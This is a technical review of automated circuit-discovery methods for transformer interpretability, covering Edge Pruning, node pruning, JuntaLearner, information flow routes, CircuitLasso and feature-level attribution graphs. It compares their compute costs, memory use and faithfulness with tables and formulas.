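| Steps | 200 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 31 min, KL 3.56 | 35 min, KL 4.17 |
| 800 | 57 min, KL 2.38 | 52 min, KL 2.41 |
| 1,600 | 112 min, KL 0.46 | 133 min, KL 0.39 |
| 3,000 | 199 min, KL 0.23 | 212 min, KL 0.19 |

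The run time depends on the number of steps, not the size of the dataset, as they argued. In the same results, 3,000 steps were enough for the large dataset, since the final circuit was slightly more faithful than the one from 200 examples. A task with more varied prompts might need more steps, but neither paper tested that at this scale.

The comparison with EAP at 100,000 examples is less convincing. EAP's circuits didn't improve with more data, so a researcher would have no reason to run it on that many. The EAP software also seems to have been slow, at 0.12 seconds per example. Zhang and Wang timed EAP at 0.016 seconds per example on a less powerful GPU. At that speed, 100,000 examples would take about 1,600 seconds, roughly half as long as Edge Pruning, although differences in prompt length could change the figure.

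Edge Pruning used 33 gigabytes on the H20. PAHQ, the faster version of ACDC, needed 5 gigabytes and 22 minutes on the same GPU, but its circuit had a KL divergence of 0.83. Most researchers with a modern GPU can run Edge Pruning, the more faithful method, on a model as small as GPT-2 small, but they may not have enough memory to run it on larger models.

### The CodeLlama-13B study

Bhaskar and colleagues also applied Edge Pruning to the instruction-tuned version of CodeLlama-13B. The model had to evaluate logical expressions with three to six truth values, such as "(True and False) or (not False)". One kind of prompt gave an instruction and the expression. The other replaced the instruction with three solved examples (few-shot prompting). They searched for a circuit for each kind of prompt to find out whether the model solves the task the same way in both cases.

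Each of the two final CodeLlama searches ran for about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs, or 1,120 GPU-hours, and used 600 gigabytes of RAM. Each took 6,000 steps with a batch size of 1. The prompts had at most 64 tokens with the instruction and 72 with the solved examples. To fit each run in memory, Bhaskar and colleagues used checkpointing and split the model's weights among the GPUs. They estimate that all the paper's experiments took about 5,000 GPU-hours, of which these two searches account for about 2,240.

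One step took about 21 seconds. The formula above gives about $1.4 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP for a 64-token prompt, which a single H100 could do in 0.04 seconds at the ideal rate used earlier. Most of the time therefore went to something other than arithmetic, probably moving weights between GPUs and reading node outputs from memory.

If the inefficiency, the number of steps and the prompt length stayed the same, a search would take about 520 GPU-hours for Llama-3-8B and 12,600 for Llama-3-70B. These are rough estimates because they scale only the arithmetic, which took up little of the measured time. The 70B estimate is still far below the 3.8 million GPU-hours estimated by scaling up a measured ACDC run, mainly because the number of steps doesn't grow with the number of edges.

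The circuits were very small. The table gives their accuracy on both kinds of prompt.

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.87 million | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Found with the instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Found with solved examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Each circuit's accuracy was within 3 percentage points of the full model's on its own kind of prompt, but the instruction circuit gave the same answer as the full model on only 90% of prompts, and the few-shot circuit on 91.25%. Disagreement on about one prompt in ten is considerable for a task with only two possible answers.

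The 653 shared edges make up 62.7% of the smaller circuit, whereas two random circuits of these sizes would share less than one edge on average. The shared edges also solve the task fairly well on their own. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that a common mechanism explains much of the model's performance with both kinds of prompt, but that it needs additional components, especially when the prompt contains solved examples.

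The difference between the two mechanisms is harder to judge, because Edge Pruning can find different circuits for the same task. On GPT-2 small, Bhaskar and colleagues trained masks from 12 random starting points per task. The resulting circuits had nearly the same sparsity and faithfulness, but two circuits for the same task typically shared only 50% to 70% of the edges that appeared in either one. By that measure, the two CodeLlama circuits share 35%, so some of the difference between them could come from chance rather than from the prompts. Estimating how much would require repeated searches on CodeLlama, which take 1,120 GPU-hours each.

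Very little of either circuit has been explained. Bhaskar and colleagues describe one pair of connected heads in the few-shot circuit. A head in layer 8 attends from an operator such as "or" to the token before it. A head in layer 10 attends from the value after the operator back to the operator, and reads what the earlier head wrote there. Together the heads could compute the value of an expression like "True or False".

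The same attention pattern appears when the left side is a long bracketed expression that the model may not have evaluated yet. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the model estimates its value, continues with the estimate and checks it later, but they didn't test this. The pair accounts for a tiny part of a circuit with 1,464 edges, and even a complete explanation of the circuit might not entirely apply to the full model. In their tests on GPT-2 small, some edges mattered in the circuit but not in the full model, perhaps because the circuit lacked the model's backup components.

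### Masks on nodes instead of edges

Haider and colleagues reduce the memory by masking nodes. A masked node sends the same mixture of its clean and corrupted output to every later node, so all nodes in a layer can again share a running sum. The model needs one such sum for the masked run and another for the corrupted run, regardless of the number of heads.

This makes it practical to use much smaller nodes. In one run, Haider and colleagues train masks for whole attention and MLP layers, single heads, and the individual neurons inside both kinds of layer. Turning off a layer also turns off everything in it. GPT-2 small needs 55,465 masks, compared with the 623 million edges between its MLP neurons. By the same count, Llama-3-8B would need about 720,000 masks, compared with 102 billion edges.

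Haider and colleagues report these figures for GPT-2 small:

| Method | Run time | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Node pruning | 350 s | 6.3 GB |
| EAP | 21 s | 72.8 GB |
| Edge Pruning | 2,756 s | 33.4 GB |
| DiscoGP | 2,926 s | 17.6 GB |

The run times for EAP and Edge Pruning match those from the earlier H100 comparison to the second, so they were probably not measured again. EAP used so much memory because the program loaded the whole dataset as one batch, and smaller batches would reduce it. The memory figure for Edge Pruning is more reliable, since it agrees with the 33 gigabytes that Wang, Yang and colleagues found.

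Node pruning is faster than Edge Pruning because each step takes about 0.1 seconds instead of 0.9. The two methods take about the same number of steps. With 200 examples, batches of 32 and 500 passes through the data, node pruning takes at least 3,000.

Node pruning produced less faithful circuits than Edge Pruning on two of three tasks. On the Mary-and-John task, the KL divergence was 0.47 for node pruning and 0.17 for Edge Pruning. On predicting "he" or "she" from a name, it was 0.34 and 0.07. On completing a year with a later one, the two were nearly equal. But on the Mary-and-John task, node pruning removed half of the MLPs and just under half of the hidden neurons in the remaining MLPs, while the Edge Pruning circuit kept every MLP.

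The training loss differs too. Edge Pruning rewards only predictions that match the full model's, whereas Haider and colleagues add a term that rewards the correct answer. This term could favour a circuit that solves the task better than the model does, which would make that circuit a poorer description of the model.

Haider and colleagues ran node pruning on Llama-3.1-8B with a single 40-gigabyte GPU. It removed 91% of the heads but only 28% of the MLPs for the Mary-and-John task, and 94.5% of the heads and 41% of the MLPs for the pronoun task. Node pruning identifies which components to keep but doesn't show which of them exchange information.

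### Fewer edge masks in DiscoGP

DiscoGP trains masks for individual weights as well as for edges. Its loss is lower when the circuit is small, when it reproduces the model's answers, and when the rest of the model can't do the task. The memory needed to train the weight masks alone is a serious obstacle in large models. Training one mask for each of 8 billion weights would take about 128 gigabytes with the Adam optimiser in 32-bit precision.

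The edge masks also require a lot of memory. Wei and colleagues could not run HuBERT or Llama-3.2-1B on a 24-gigabyte GPU with edge search turned on. For some models that did fit, they had to reduce the batch to one or two examples. They describe the memory use as quartic because it grows with the number of edges, which scales as $H^2B^2$ for $B$ layers and $H$ heads per layer.

They solve this with the restricted graph from their speech experiments, in which each head reads only from its own layer and the one before. The number of edge masks then grows with $H^2B + HB^2$, so doubling both $H$ and $B$ multiplies it by 8 instead of 16. The restriction let them run all their models on 48-gigabyte GPUs, whereas the original version also needed 80-gigabyte ones. Wei and colleagues report that it gave the best balance of memory and accuracy, both on the speech tasks and on text tasks with GPT-2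 and Llama-3.2-1B.

The saving from dropping edges depends on how the program assembles the inputs. The masks are too small to fill a GPU, so memory use that grows with the number of edges suggests that the program stores a separate masked vector for each edge. In Llama-3.2-1B, with 386,713 edges and vectors of 2,048 entries, these vectors would take 1.6 gigabytes per token in 16-bit precision, and dropping most edges would free most of that memory. If the program stored only the finished mixtures, dropping edges would save computation but little memory, because each head would still need its own mixture, even if it combined only two layers.

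### Patching whole sets of heads

Node masks blend clean and corrupted values during training. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, instead patch whole sets of heads and learn which sets matter. Their method, JuntaLearner, gives each head a score and repeats these steps:

1. Add random noise to all scores and select the $k$ heads with the highest results.
2. Patch the selected heads together and measure how far the preference for the correct answer falls.
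3. Use an approximate gradient to raise the scores of heads that belong to damaging sets.
4. Reduce $k$ in stages, so that the search moves from large sets to small ones.

If a name mover head and its backup are in the same set, patching them together reveals an effect that patching either one alone would miss. The program can also hold some later heads at their clean values so that they can't compensate. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched each group normally in GPT-2 small, the measured effect was 0.74 for the backup name movers and 0.14 for the regular ones. With later heads held fixed, it was 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the regular name movers.

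Exact patching needs a pass for every head on every prompt. JuntaLearner's number of passes depends on the number of steps, sets and prompts, which the researcher chooses. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching. On GPT-2 small and Qwen3-1.7B, JuntaLearner was 2 to 8 times slower than exact patching, because there were fewer heads and each pass was quick. Its advantage on large models also depends on more heads not requiring more training steps.

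JuntaLearner's circuits were only slightly better than those found by exact patching of single heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored the circuits across 15 combinations of model and task, with 1 as the best possible score. With one configuration per model, JuntaLearner scored 0.59 for faithfulness, the same as exact patching. For the damage caused by patching the circuit, it scored 0.65, compared with 0.64 for exact patching. Adjusting the settings for each task raised JuntaLearner's scores to 0.61 for faithfulness and 0.67 for damage, but required more runs.

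Most of the benefit came from starting with large sets. Holding later heads fixed lowered all the scores on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. It helped only on Qwen3-1.7B, where the circuits did less damage to other tasks. The main experiments cover attention heads, not edges. Patching a set of edges would again require a separate input for every node, which would cause the same memory problem as in Edge Pruning.

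### Narrowing the search before pruning

Bhaskar and colleagues suggest running a fast method such as EAP before Edge Pruning. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. Its method, HAP, uses EAP to discard low-scoring edges and then trains masks on the rest. The EAP scores also set the masks' starting values, which favor the edges that EAP ranked highly.

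| Method | Run time | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 4 s | – | 3.13 |
| Edge Pruning | 2,921 s | 0.190 | 3.48 |
| HAP | 1,579 s | 0.188 | 3.42 |

All circuits had a sparsity of about 94%. HAP took 46% less time than Edge Pruning and produced an almost equally faithful circuit. Gu and colleagues used the same training settings as Bhaskar and colleagues but don't explain whether each step became faster or training ended sooner, so the gain on a larger model is hard to predict. They tested only this one model and task. An entry in a 2025 shared task on locating circuits also combined the two approaches by starting edge pruning from EAP-IG scores.

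The first stage needs a low cut-off. When Gu and colleagues used EAP alone to find a very sparse circuit, it missed some of the S-inhibition heads, which are essential for the task but get low scores individually. HAP kept all four S-inhibition heads because it set the EAP cut-off very low and then used training to select from the remaining edges. Gu and colleagues didn't optimise the cut-off, so it is unclear how many edges the first stage can safely discard.

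The second stage can't recover what EAP discards in the first, which may include backup heads and edges whose importance EAP underestimates. The same problem arises when ACDC follows EAP. Using the EAP scores only as starting values for the masks would be safer, since gradient descent could still raise a mask that began too low. But this would keep every edge in the graph, so it wouldn't reduce memory use.

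Discarding edges doesn't necessarily save much memory. A head that keeps 5 of its 500 incoming edges still needs its own mixed query, key and value inputs. Only removing the whole head eliminates them, so node pruning is the more useful first stage when memory is the limit. Haider and colleagues pruned nodes and then edges in GPT-2 small. On the Mary-and-John task, adding the edge stage raised the share of removed edges from 93.4% to 97.1% and used 1.3 gigabytes more memory than the 6.3 gigabytes needed for node pruning. Faithfulness hardly changed, with a KL divergence of 0.64 before edge pruning and 0.63 after.

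For Llama-3.1-8B, the node circuit for the same task has about 92 heads and 23 MLPs. Edge Pruning on these components would need about 300 mixed inputs instead of 3,105, or 2.5 megabytes per token instead of 25. There could be at most about 18,000 edges between these nodes, fewer than GPT-2 small has in total. Haider and colleagues don't report this second stage for the 8-billion-parameter model. Any backup head that node pruning removed would also be missing from the final circuit.

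## Working from forward passes alone

EAP and Edge Pruning need backward passes, and exact patching needs a forward pass for every edge. Some methods avoid both by running the model normally, storing its activations and inferring the connections from them. These methods need little memory, and the simplest, information flow routes, also needs no corrupted prompts. But they measure how much a component contributes to a sum, or how closely two components vary together, rather than the effect of an intervention.

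### Tracing information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita instead build a graph whose nodes are the states of the residual stream, with one state after each attention layer and one after each MLP at every token position. Each edge into a state is one of the vectors that add up to it, which can be the previous state, the MLP's output, or one attention head's contribution from one token position.

If a state $y$ is the sum of vectors $z_1, \dots, z_m$, the weight of edge $j$ is

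$$w_j = \frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k}, \qquad p_j = \max\big(\|y\|_1 - \|z_j - y\|_1,\; 0\big)$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. A vector close to the total gets a large weight. In an invented example, $(3, 1)$, $(2, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$ add up to $(4, 2)$. Their values of $p$ are 4, 3 and 0, so their weights are 57%, 43% and 0%. The last vector gets no weight because it points away from the total, although removing it would change the total.

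The method splits up an attention layer's output by treating the attention weights and the normalisation scale factor as constants. Each head's output is then a sum with one term per source position. The trace starts from the final state at the last token, keeps every incoming edge whose weight exceeds a threshold (0.01 to 0.04 in the experiments), moves to the states those edges come from, and repeats.

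The method needs no corrupted prompt because the weights compare parts of one sum within one run. It therefore works on any text, including text with no natural counterpart. Backup heads also can't hide a head's contribution, because the method removes nothing they could compensate for.

Edges run only between neighbouring states, so their number grows in proportion to the number of heads instead of its square, though it still grows with the square of the prompt length. At four operations per vector entry, scoring every edge in either Llama 2-7B or Llama-3-70B takes about 1% as much arithmetic as the forward pass for a 20-token prompt and about 60% for a 1,000-token prompt. The stored states take up about half a megabyte per token in Llama 2-7B.

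The method took 5 seconds on 50 Mary-and-John examples in GPT-2 small, or 0.1 seconds per example, while Conmy and colleagues reported 8 minutes for ACDC. That is much faster than exact patching but not faster than gradient methods, since EAP also takes about 0.1 seconds per example or less, though on different hardware.

Using only forward passes saves compute but loses detail. A route can show that an S-inhibition head wrote to the residual stream and that a name mover head later wrote to it, but not that the name mover read the S-inhibition head's output. Because the attention weights are treated as constants, the route also leaves out the S-inhibition head's effect on where the name mover attends.

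### What the routes showed in Llama 2-7B

On the Mary-and-John task, the routes in GPT-2 small consisted largely of heads that Wang and colleagues had found by patching, along with several heads that were active on almost every prompt. These general-purpose heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for sentences with three different names, but this comparison again requires a second set of prompts.

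They then measured the importance of components in Llama 2-7B on 1,000 sentences of ordinary web text. Several heads mainly passed on information from the previous token, and nearly all of these were by far the most important heads in their layers. Other heads, in the early layers, combined the pieces of words that the tokeniser had split.

In most layers, the attention heads and MLPs added almost nothing to the residual stream at the first full stop in a text. That full stop served much the same role for later tokens as the marker at the beginning of a text. This happened even when the full stop was part of an abbreviation, as in "St. Thomas".

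Some heads were specialised. The most important heads for addition were among the least important on web text, and different heads were important for code and for languages other than English. Ferrando and Voita also examined the weights of some specialised heads and found that one code head promoted tokens such as "iOS" and "Xcode", which supports the idea that it deals with technology. They did not disable these heads, so the results don't show whether the model's performance on code or arithmetic depends on them.

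### How well contributions predict effects

Mueller and colleagues tested the routes by intervention, using a version adapted to edges between heads and MLPs. They built circuits of ten sizes, gave everything outside each circuit corrupted values, and measured how far the circuits' faithfulness was from 1 on average. The table shows this distance for Llama-3.1-8B, where zero is best.

| Task | Information flow routes | EAP-IG | Random edges |
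|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Arithmetic | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Multiple choice about colours | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Science questions, easy | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| Science questions, hard | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.74 |

On the Mary-and-John task, the routes did worse than random edges. The test favours EAP-IG because EAP-IG finds its circuit using the same corrupted prompts as the test, whereas the routes include everything that contributes to the prediction. On a small model trained to contain a known circuit, both methods scored 0.71 at recovering the edges, where 0.5 is chance.

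The adaptation may also have hurt the routes. The adapted formula scores an edge by comparing the sender's output with the receiver's whole input. Because all heads in a layer read the same residual stream, a sender gets the same score for every head in that layer. In Llama-3-8B, the formula would produce only about 35,000 distinct scores for 1.59 million edges.

### Following one head through the network

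Contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T) follows a head's contribution through all later layers instead of only to the next sum. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, split the head's output into its average over a reference dataset and the deviation from that average. Fixed rules carry both parts through each layer so that they add up to the true activation. If the deviation part is large in a later head, the earlier head gets a high score for its effect on that head.

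The search begins at the output, selects the highest-scoring heads, then looks for the heads that matter most to those. An optional step removes unnecessary heads by running the model without them, which is an intervention.

The two parts add up exactly, but the division between them is partly a convention. Attention multiplies queries by keys, and the rules attribute a product to the source head only if that head influenced both the query and the key. If an S-inhibition head changes only a name mover's query, the resulting change in attention scores would not be attributed to it. Hsu and colleagues nevertheless found three of the four S-inhibition heads, along with some other candidates.

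CD-T reportedly took seconds on an A100, compared with hours for ACDC, and EAP took about as long as CD-T. The largest model tested was GPT-2 small, and the circuits contained only attention heads. CD-T's score for recovering manually found heads averaged 0.97 over three tasks. For the Mary-and-John task, the reference averages came from sentences with three different names, so the method still depended on a designed dataset.

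CD-T takes about one forward pass per source head per round, roughly the same as patching the head exactly, but that pass measures the head's contribution to many later heads at once. With 25 examples of 20 tokens and the ideal rate used earlier, one round would take about 20 seconds for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3-8B and 15 minutes for the 5,120 heads of Llama-3-70B. Treating each token position separately would raise these times to about 7 minutes and 5 hours. EAP's number of passes doesn't grow with the number of heads, so CD-T becomes slower relative to EAP as models grow.

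### Replacing interventions with regression

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, look for statistical relationships between activations. Their method, CircuitLasso, works as follows:

1. Run the model on all prompts and store the outputs of the chosen components.
2. Average each output over the tokens of the prompt.
3. Use linear regression to predict each component's values from those of all earlier components, with a penalty that sets weak coefficients to zero.
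4. Draw an edge for each important coefficient that remains.

If $X$ contains the averaged activations, with one column per prompt, the regression solves

$$\min_A\; \|X - A^\top X\|_F^2 + \lambda \|A\|_1$$

where $A$ contains the coefficients and may only link earlier components to later ones. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer edges. For $M$ prompts and $P$ components with $d$ values each, reaching a solution within $\epsilon$ of the optimum takes computation on the order of

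$$\frac{M\,P(P-1)\,d^2}{2\sqrt{\epsilon}}$$

This cost doesn't depend on prompt length because the regression uses one averaged vector per prompt. EAP-IG has to run its additional passes over every token, so long prompts favour CircuitLasso. For a model with $L$ layers, whose MLPs are $f$ times as wide as the stream, Yin and colleagues derive that CircuitLasso takes less computation if the number of tokens $n$ satisfies

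$$n > \frac{P(P-1)}{24L(2+f)\sqrt{\epsilon}} \quad (n \ll d) \qquad \text{or} \qquad n > \sqrt{\frac{P(P-1)\,d}{24L\sqrt{\epsilon}}} \quad (n \gg d)$$

For Llama-3-8B with $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$, the threshold is about 95 tokens if the components are whole attention layers and MLPs ($P = 64$). With separate heads ($P = 1{,}056$), it is about 24,000 tokens, because the number of pairs again grows with the square of the number of components. These figures are rough because the derivation drops constant factors and counts only one additional forward and backward pass for EAP-IG. Counting five steps would lower the thresholds to about 18 tokens and 11,000 tokens.

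Yin and colleagues tested the method on InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits. They used 16 synthetic tasks and a version of the Mary-and-John task. The structural error is the total number of missing and wrongly included edges. The last column covers only the synthetic tasks.

| Method | Mean run time | Mean structural error | True edges found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 33.7 s | 3.61 | 30% |
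| EAP-IG | 49.1 s | 2.98 | 49% |
| CircuitLasso | 16.3 s | 3.16 | 40% |

CircuitLasso was three times as fast as EAP-IG and nearly as accurate, but neither method was very accurate. The synthetic circuits have only two to eight edges, so a method that returned no edges would have an average error of 3.3. CircuitLasso's average error was about 2.4 and EAP-IG's was 2.2. The run times are also a weak guide to larger models, because a pass through such a small transformer takes very little arithmetic.

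On Gemma-2-9B, the largest model in the experiments, CircuitLasso selected relevant sparse autoencoder (SAE) features from one layer but did not look for edges between components. The task was to predict people's professions from their biographies without relying on gender. Selecting the features took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT, a method based on patching. A person then identified which of the selected features encoded gender. After Yin and colleagues removed those features and retrained the classifier, accuracy was 96.9% with CircuitLasso and 96.0% with SHIFT.

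The paper describes this selection as equivalent to training a sparse linear classifier on the features. The eightfold speedup therefore applies to choosing features for a prediction, not to finding a circuit across the layers of a 9-billion-parameter model.

### Which results need a patching check

A regression coefficient can be large even if one component doesn't affect the other. Two heads that both respond to a repeated name will vary together, whether or not one reads the other's output. In a circuit for judging grammar in GPT-2 small, Yin and colleagues found a link from a feature for hunger and thirst to a feature for words ending in "-self". They attribute this link to the two features often occurring in the same sentences, and warn against reading the coefficients as exact causal effects.

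They also tested the circuit by intervening on the model itself to remove features. To test individual edges, however, they set coefficients to zero in the regression. This shows which edges the regression relies on, but not whether the language model uses them.

Stored activations are enough for descriptive results, such as showing that a head adds a large vector to the residual stream when the model processes code. Patching is necessary to conclude that the model depends on that head to write code, that one head uses another's output, or that removing a component would change an answer.

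Repeating the analysis on different sets of prompts can remove some accidental edges without any patching. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition to locate circuits, filtering out components with unstable contributions was among the most effective techniques. But two heads with a common cause will vary together on every set of prompts, so repeating the analysis would not remove the false edge between them.

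Patching a shortlist is feasible. Fifty heads have at most 3,675 edges among them, about a quarter as many as the shortlist of 100 heads considered earlier. Under the same assumptions, testing these edges takes between 10 GPU-minutes and 40 GPU-hours for Llama-3-8B, and between 1.4 and 350 GPU-hours for Llama-3-70B. Running the 50 heads together as a circuit, with all other heads corrupted, takes only a few passes. These tests need corrupted prompts or average activations, even if the original search did not.

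Testing the shortlisted edges can reveal false ones but can't recover missing ones, which made up 81% of CircuitLasso's errors on the synthetic tasks. A researcher could also test a random sample of the discarded edges. But even if none of 300 sampled edges mattered, up to about 1% of the rest still could, at 95% confidence. In Llama-3-8B, that is about 16,000 edges, more than ten times as many as in either circuit that Edge Pruning found in CodeLlama-13B.

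## Finding circuits over learned features

The methods described so far mostly return circuits of heads and MLPs, and a person still has to work out what each component does. This is difficult because one head or neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore also search for circuits among learned features, which usually respond to something narrower, such as plural nouns or words about nursing. Once the features exist, finding a circuit for a short prompt takes little compute. Most of the compute goes into training the dictionaries that define the features, and these dictionaries can have many times more parameters than the model.

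### From neurons to features

Neurons probably respond to unrelated things because of superposition: a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo this. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write an activation $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Each feature has a fixed direction $v_i$ and an activation $f_i(x)$, which is zero for most features at any given token. The vector $b$ is constant, and the error $\epsilon(x)$ is the part of the model's activation that the SAE does not reconstruct.

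Marks and colleagues asked machine learning researchers interested in AI safety to rate how interpretable neurons and features were on a scale from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 33, random features 53, and features from a circuit for classifying professions 82. Raters with other backgrounds might give different scores.

An SAE describes the activation at one place in the model. An MLP often lies between two such places, and its nonlinear computation makes it hard to attribute a change in a later feature to an earlier feature. A transcoder avoids this problem by taking the MLP's input and predicting its output through sparse features, so these features can replace the MLP.

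### Why only active features matter

With 32,768 features in each layer of Llama-3-8B, each pair of layers has about 1.07 billion possible edges between features, and all 496 pairs have 533 billion in total. That is about five times the number of possible edges between the model's MLP neurons. Doubling the number of features in every layer quadruples the number of possible edges.

An inactive feature adds nothing to the sum, however, so a search on one prompt can ignore it. If 100 features are active in each layer at a given token, two layers have 10,000 possible edges at that position, about 100,000 times fewer. A larger dictionary doesn't increase this count as long as the number of active features stays the same. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) had to strengthen the sparsity penalty to keep that number constant when training larger dictionaries for Anthropic's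 language model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Ignoring inactive features can hide part of the explanation. Haiku has "can't answer" features that switch off when features for a known person or thing are active. Explaining why the model answers a question requires knowing what switched off the "can't answer" features, but a graph of active features leaves them out. Ameisen and colleagues found these inactive features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", but the method otherwise doesn't need paired prompts.

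### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues apply attribution patching to features instead of heads. Their main test was subject–verb agreement, where changing "The teacher" to "The teachers" should change the next word from "is" to "are". The search has three steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and use SAEs to split the activations into features and errors, which all become nodes.
2. Score every node by attribution patching and keep the nodes whose scores exceed a threshold.
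3. Score the edges between the remaining nodes and keep those above a second threshold.

For an edge from an earlier node $u$ to a later node $d$, the score is

$$\nabla_d m \;\cdot\; \nabla_u d \;\cdot\; (\tilde{u} - u)$$

where $m$ is the metric and $\tilde{u}$ is the value of $u$ on the corrupted prompt. The middle factor measures how $d$ responds to $u$, and computing it takes a backward pass that starts at $d$. The number of these passes therefore depends on how many nodes survive the second step, not on the size of the dictionary. For edges between residual-stream nodes in neighbouring layers, the program also subtracts the effects that run through the attention and MLP nodes in between.

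Error nodes would make this much slower without a shortcut. Each error is a vector, so a simple program would need a separate backward pass for every entry, or 4,096 passes in Llama-3-8B. Marks and colleagues first take the dot product of the error and its gradient, which gives a single number, so they need only one pass.

They also averaged the gradient over ten points, much as EAP-IG does. This corrected the scores in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where the ordinary gradient underestimated the true effects. Their version can't process a node together with nodes that depend on it, so the number of passes grows with the depth of the model. With three SAEs in every layer, ten points would require 960 forward and backward passes in Llama-3-8B and 2,400 in Llama-3-70B. For 200 prompts of 20 tokens at the ideal rate used earlier, this would take about 8 GPU-minutes and 2.8 GPU-hours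 respectively, not counting the arithmetic in the SAEs. Marks and colleagues say they could use this version because their models were small.

Marks and colleagues tested the method on Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters. On agreement tasks, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. This comparison is biased towards features because some of the nodes are errors, and each error can carry as much information as hundreds of neurons. When they removed the errors in the residual stream, performance collapsed.

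Small circuits were useful even when they were incomplete. In the original SHIFT experiment, Marks and colleagues used a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female. (SHIFT is the method compared with CircuitLasso earlier.) They found a circuit of 67 features, read through them and removed 55 that seemed unrelated to profession. Accuracy on a balanced set of biographies rose from 62% to 88.5%, and to 93% after they retrained the classifier. They could not do the same with neurons, because almost none of the neurons were interpretable to them.

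### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the output of the MLP in that layer and in every later one. The predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ contains the feature activations at layer $\ell'$ and each $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a decoder, a matrix that turns activations into a contribution to the output. Models often amplify the same information in many successive layers. Single-layer transcoders then need a similar feature in each of those layers, while one cross-layer feature can cover them all.

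An attribution graph describes how the model produced one particular token. In one example, the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" leads to "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues build the graph as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the active features, the attention patterns and the scale factors used in normalisation.
2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder, add back the errors as constants so that the output matches exactly, and hold the attention patterns and scale factors fixed.
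3. For each active feature and each likely output token, run one backward pass to find the direct contribution of every earlier node.
4. Remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
5. Group features with similar roles by hand, then change their activations in the real model to test the explanation.

After the second step, the only nonlinear operation left is the threshold that determines whether a feature is active. The edge from source $s$ to target $t$ is then the source's activation times a weight, $A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$, and a feature's input before the threshold is the sum of its incoming edges. For example, a hypothetical "say DAG" feature that receives 0.6 from a feature for "Digital", 0.5 from one for "Analytics" and −0.1 from an error has an input of 1.0. Computing the edges requires no corrupted prompt, and the edge weights are exact within the simplified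 model.

The third step takes most of the compute. Ameisen and colleagues report on the order of 100 active features per token position, so a 20-token prompt would have about 2,000. At the ideal rate, 2,000 backward passes take at most 1.6 seconds in Llama-3-8B and 14 seconds in Llama-3-70B. The time grows with the square of the prompt length, because a longer prompt has more active features and each pass takes longer. For a 1,000-token prompt, the same estimate gives 67 minutes for the 8B model and nearly 10 hours for the 70B model. A table of all edges between that prompt's 100,000 features would take 40 gigabytes in 32-bit precision.

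For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues therefore start from the output and compute incoming edges only for the nodes that seem most influential so far. They measure influence by making all edge weights positive and scaling them so that the inputs of each node add up to 1. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of these scaled weights, the total influence along paths of any length is

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

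With the default settings, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. It reduces the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500.

Even so, a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and takes a person considerable time to read. It takes longer when one concept is split across several similar features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger dictionaries tended to split concepts even more finely.

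Addition was easier to study because Ameisen and colleagues could measure each feature on every pair of numbers in a fixed range. In Haiku, one group of features detects pairs such as a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Other features promote answers of about the right size, and the model combines these parallel calculations. Even in this simple case, the researchers mislabelled several features when they looked only at the texts that activated them. In a companion paper, they applied the same method to planning, hallucinations and refusals in Haiku.

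### The size of a cross-layer transcoder

Suppose a model has $L$ layers of width $d$ and each layer's dictionary has $N$ features. A transcoder needs an encoder, which computes the activations, and at least one decoder, each with $Nd$ parameters. One single-layer transcoder per layer gives $2LNd$ parameters in total. A CLT has the same $L$ encoders but $L(L+1)/2$ decoders, because features in the first layer write to $L$ layers, those in the second to $L-1$, and so on. Its total is

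$$Nd\left(L + \frac{L(L+1)}{2}\right)$$

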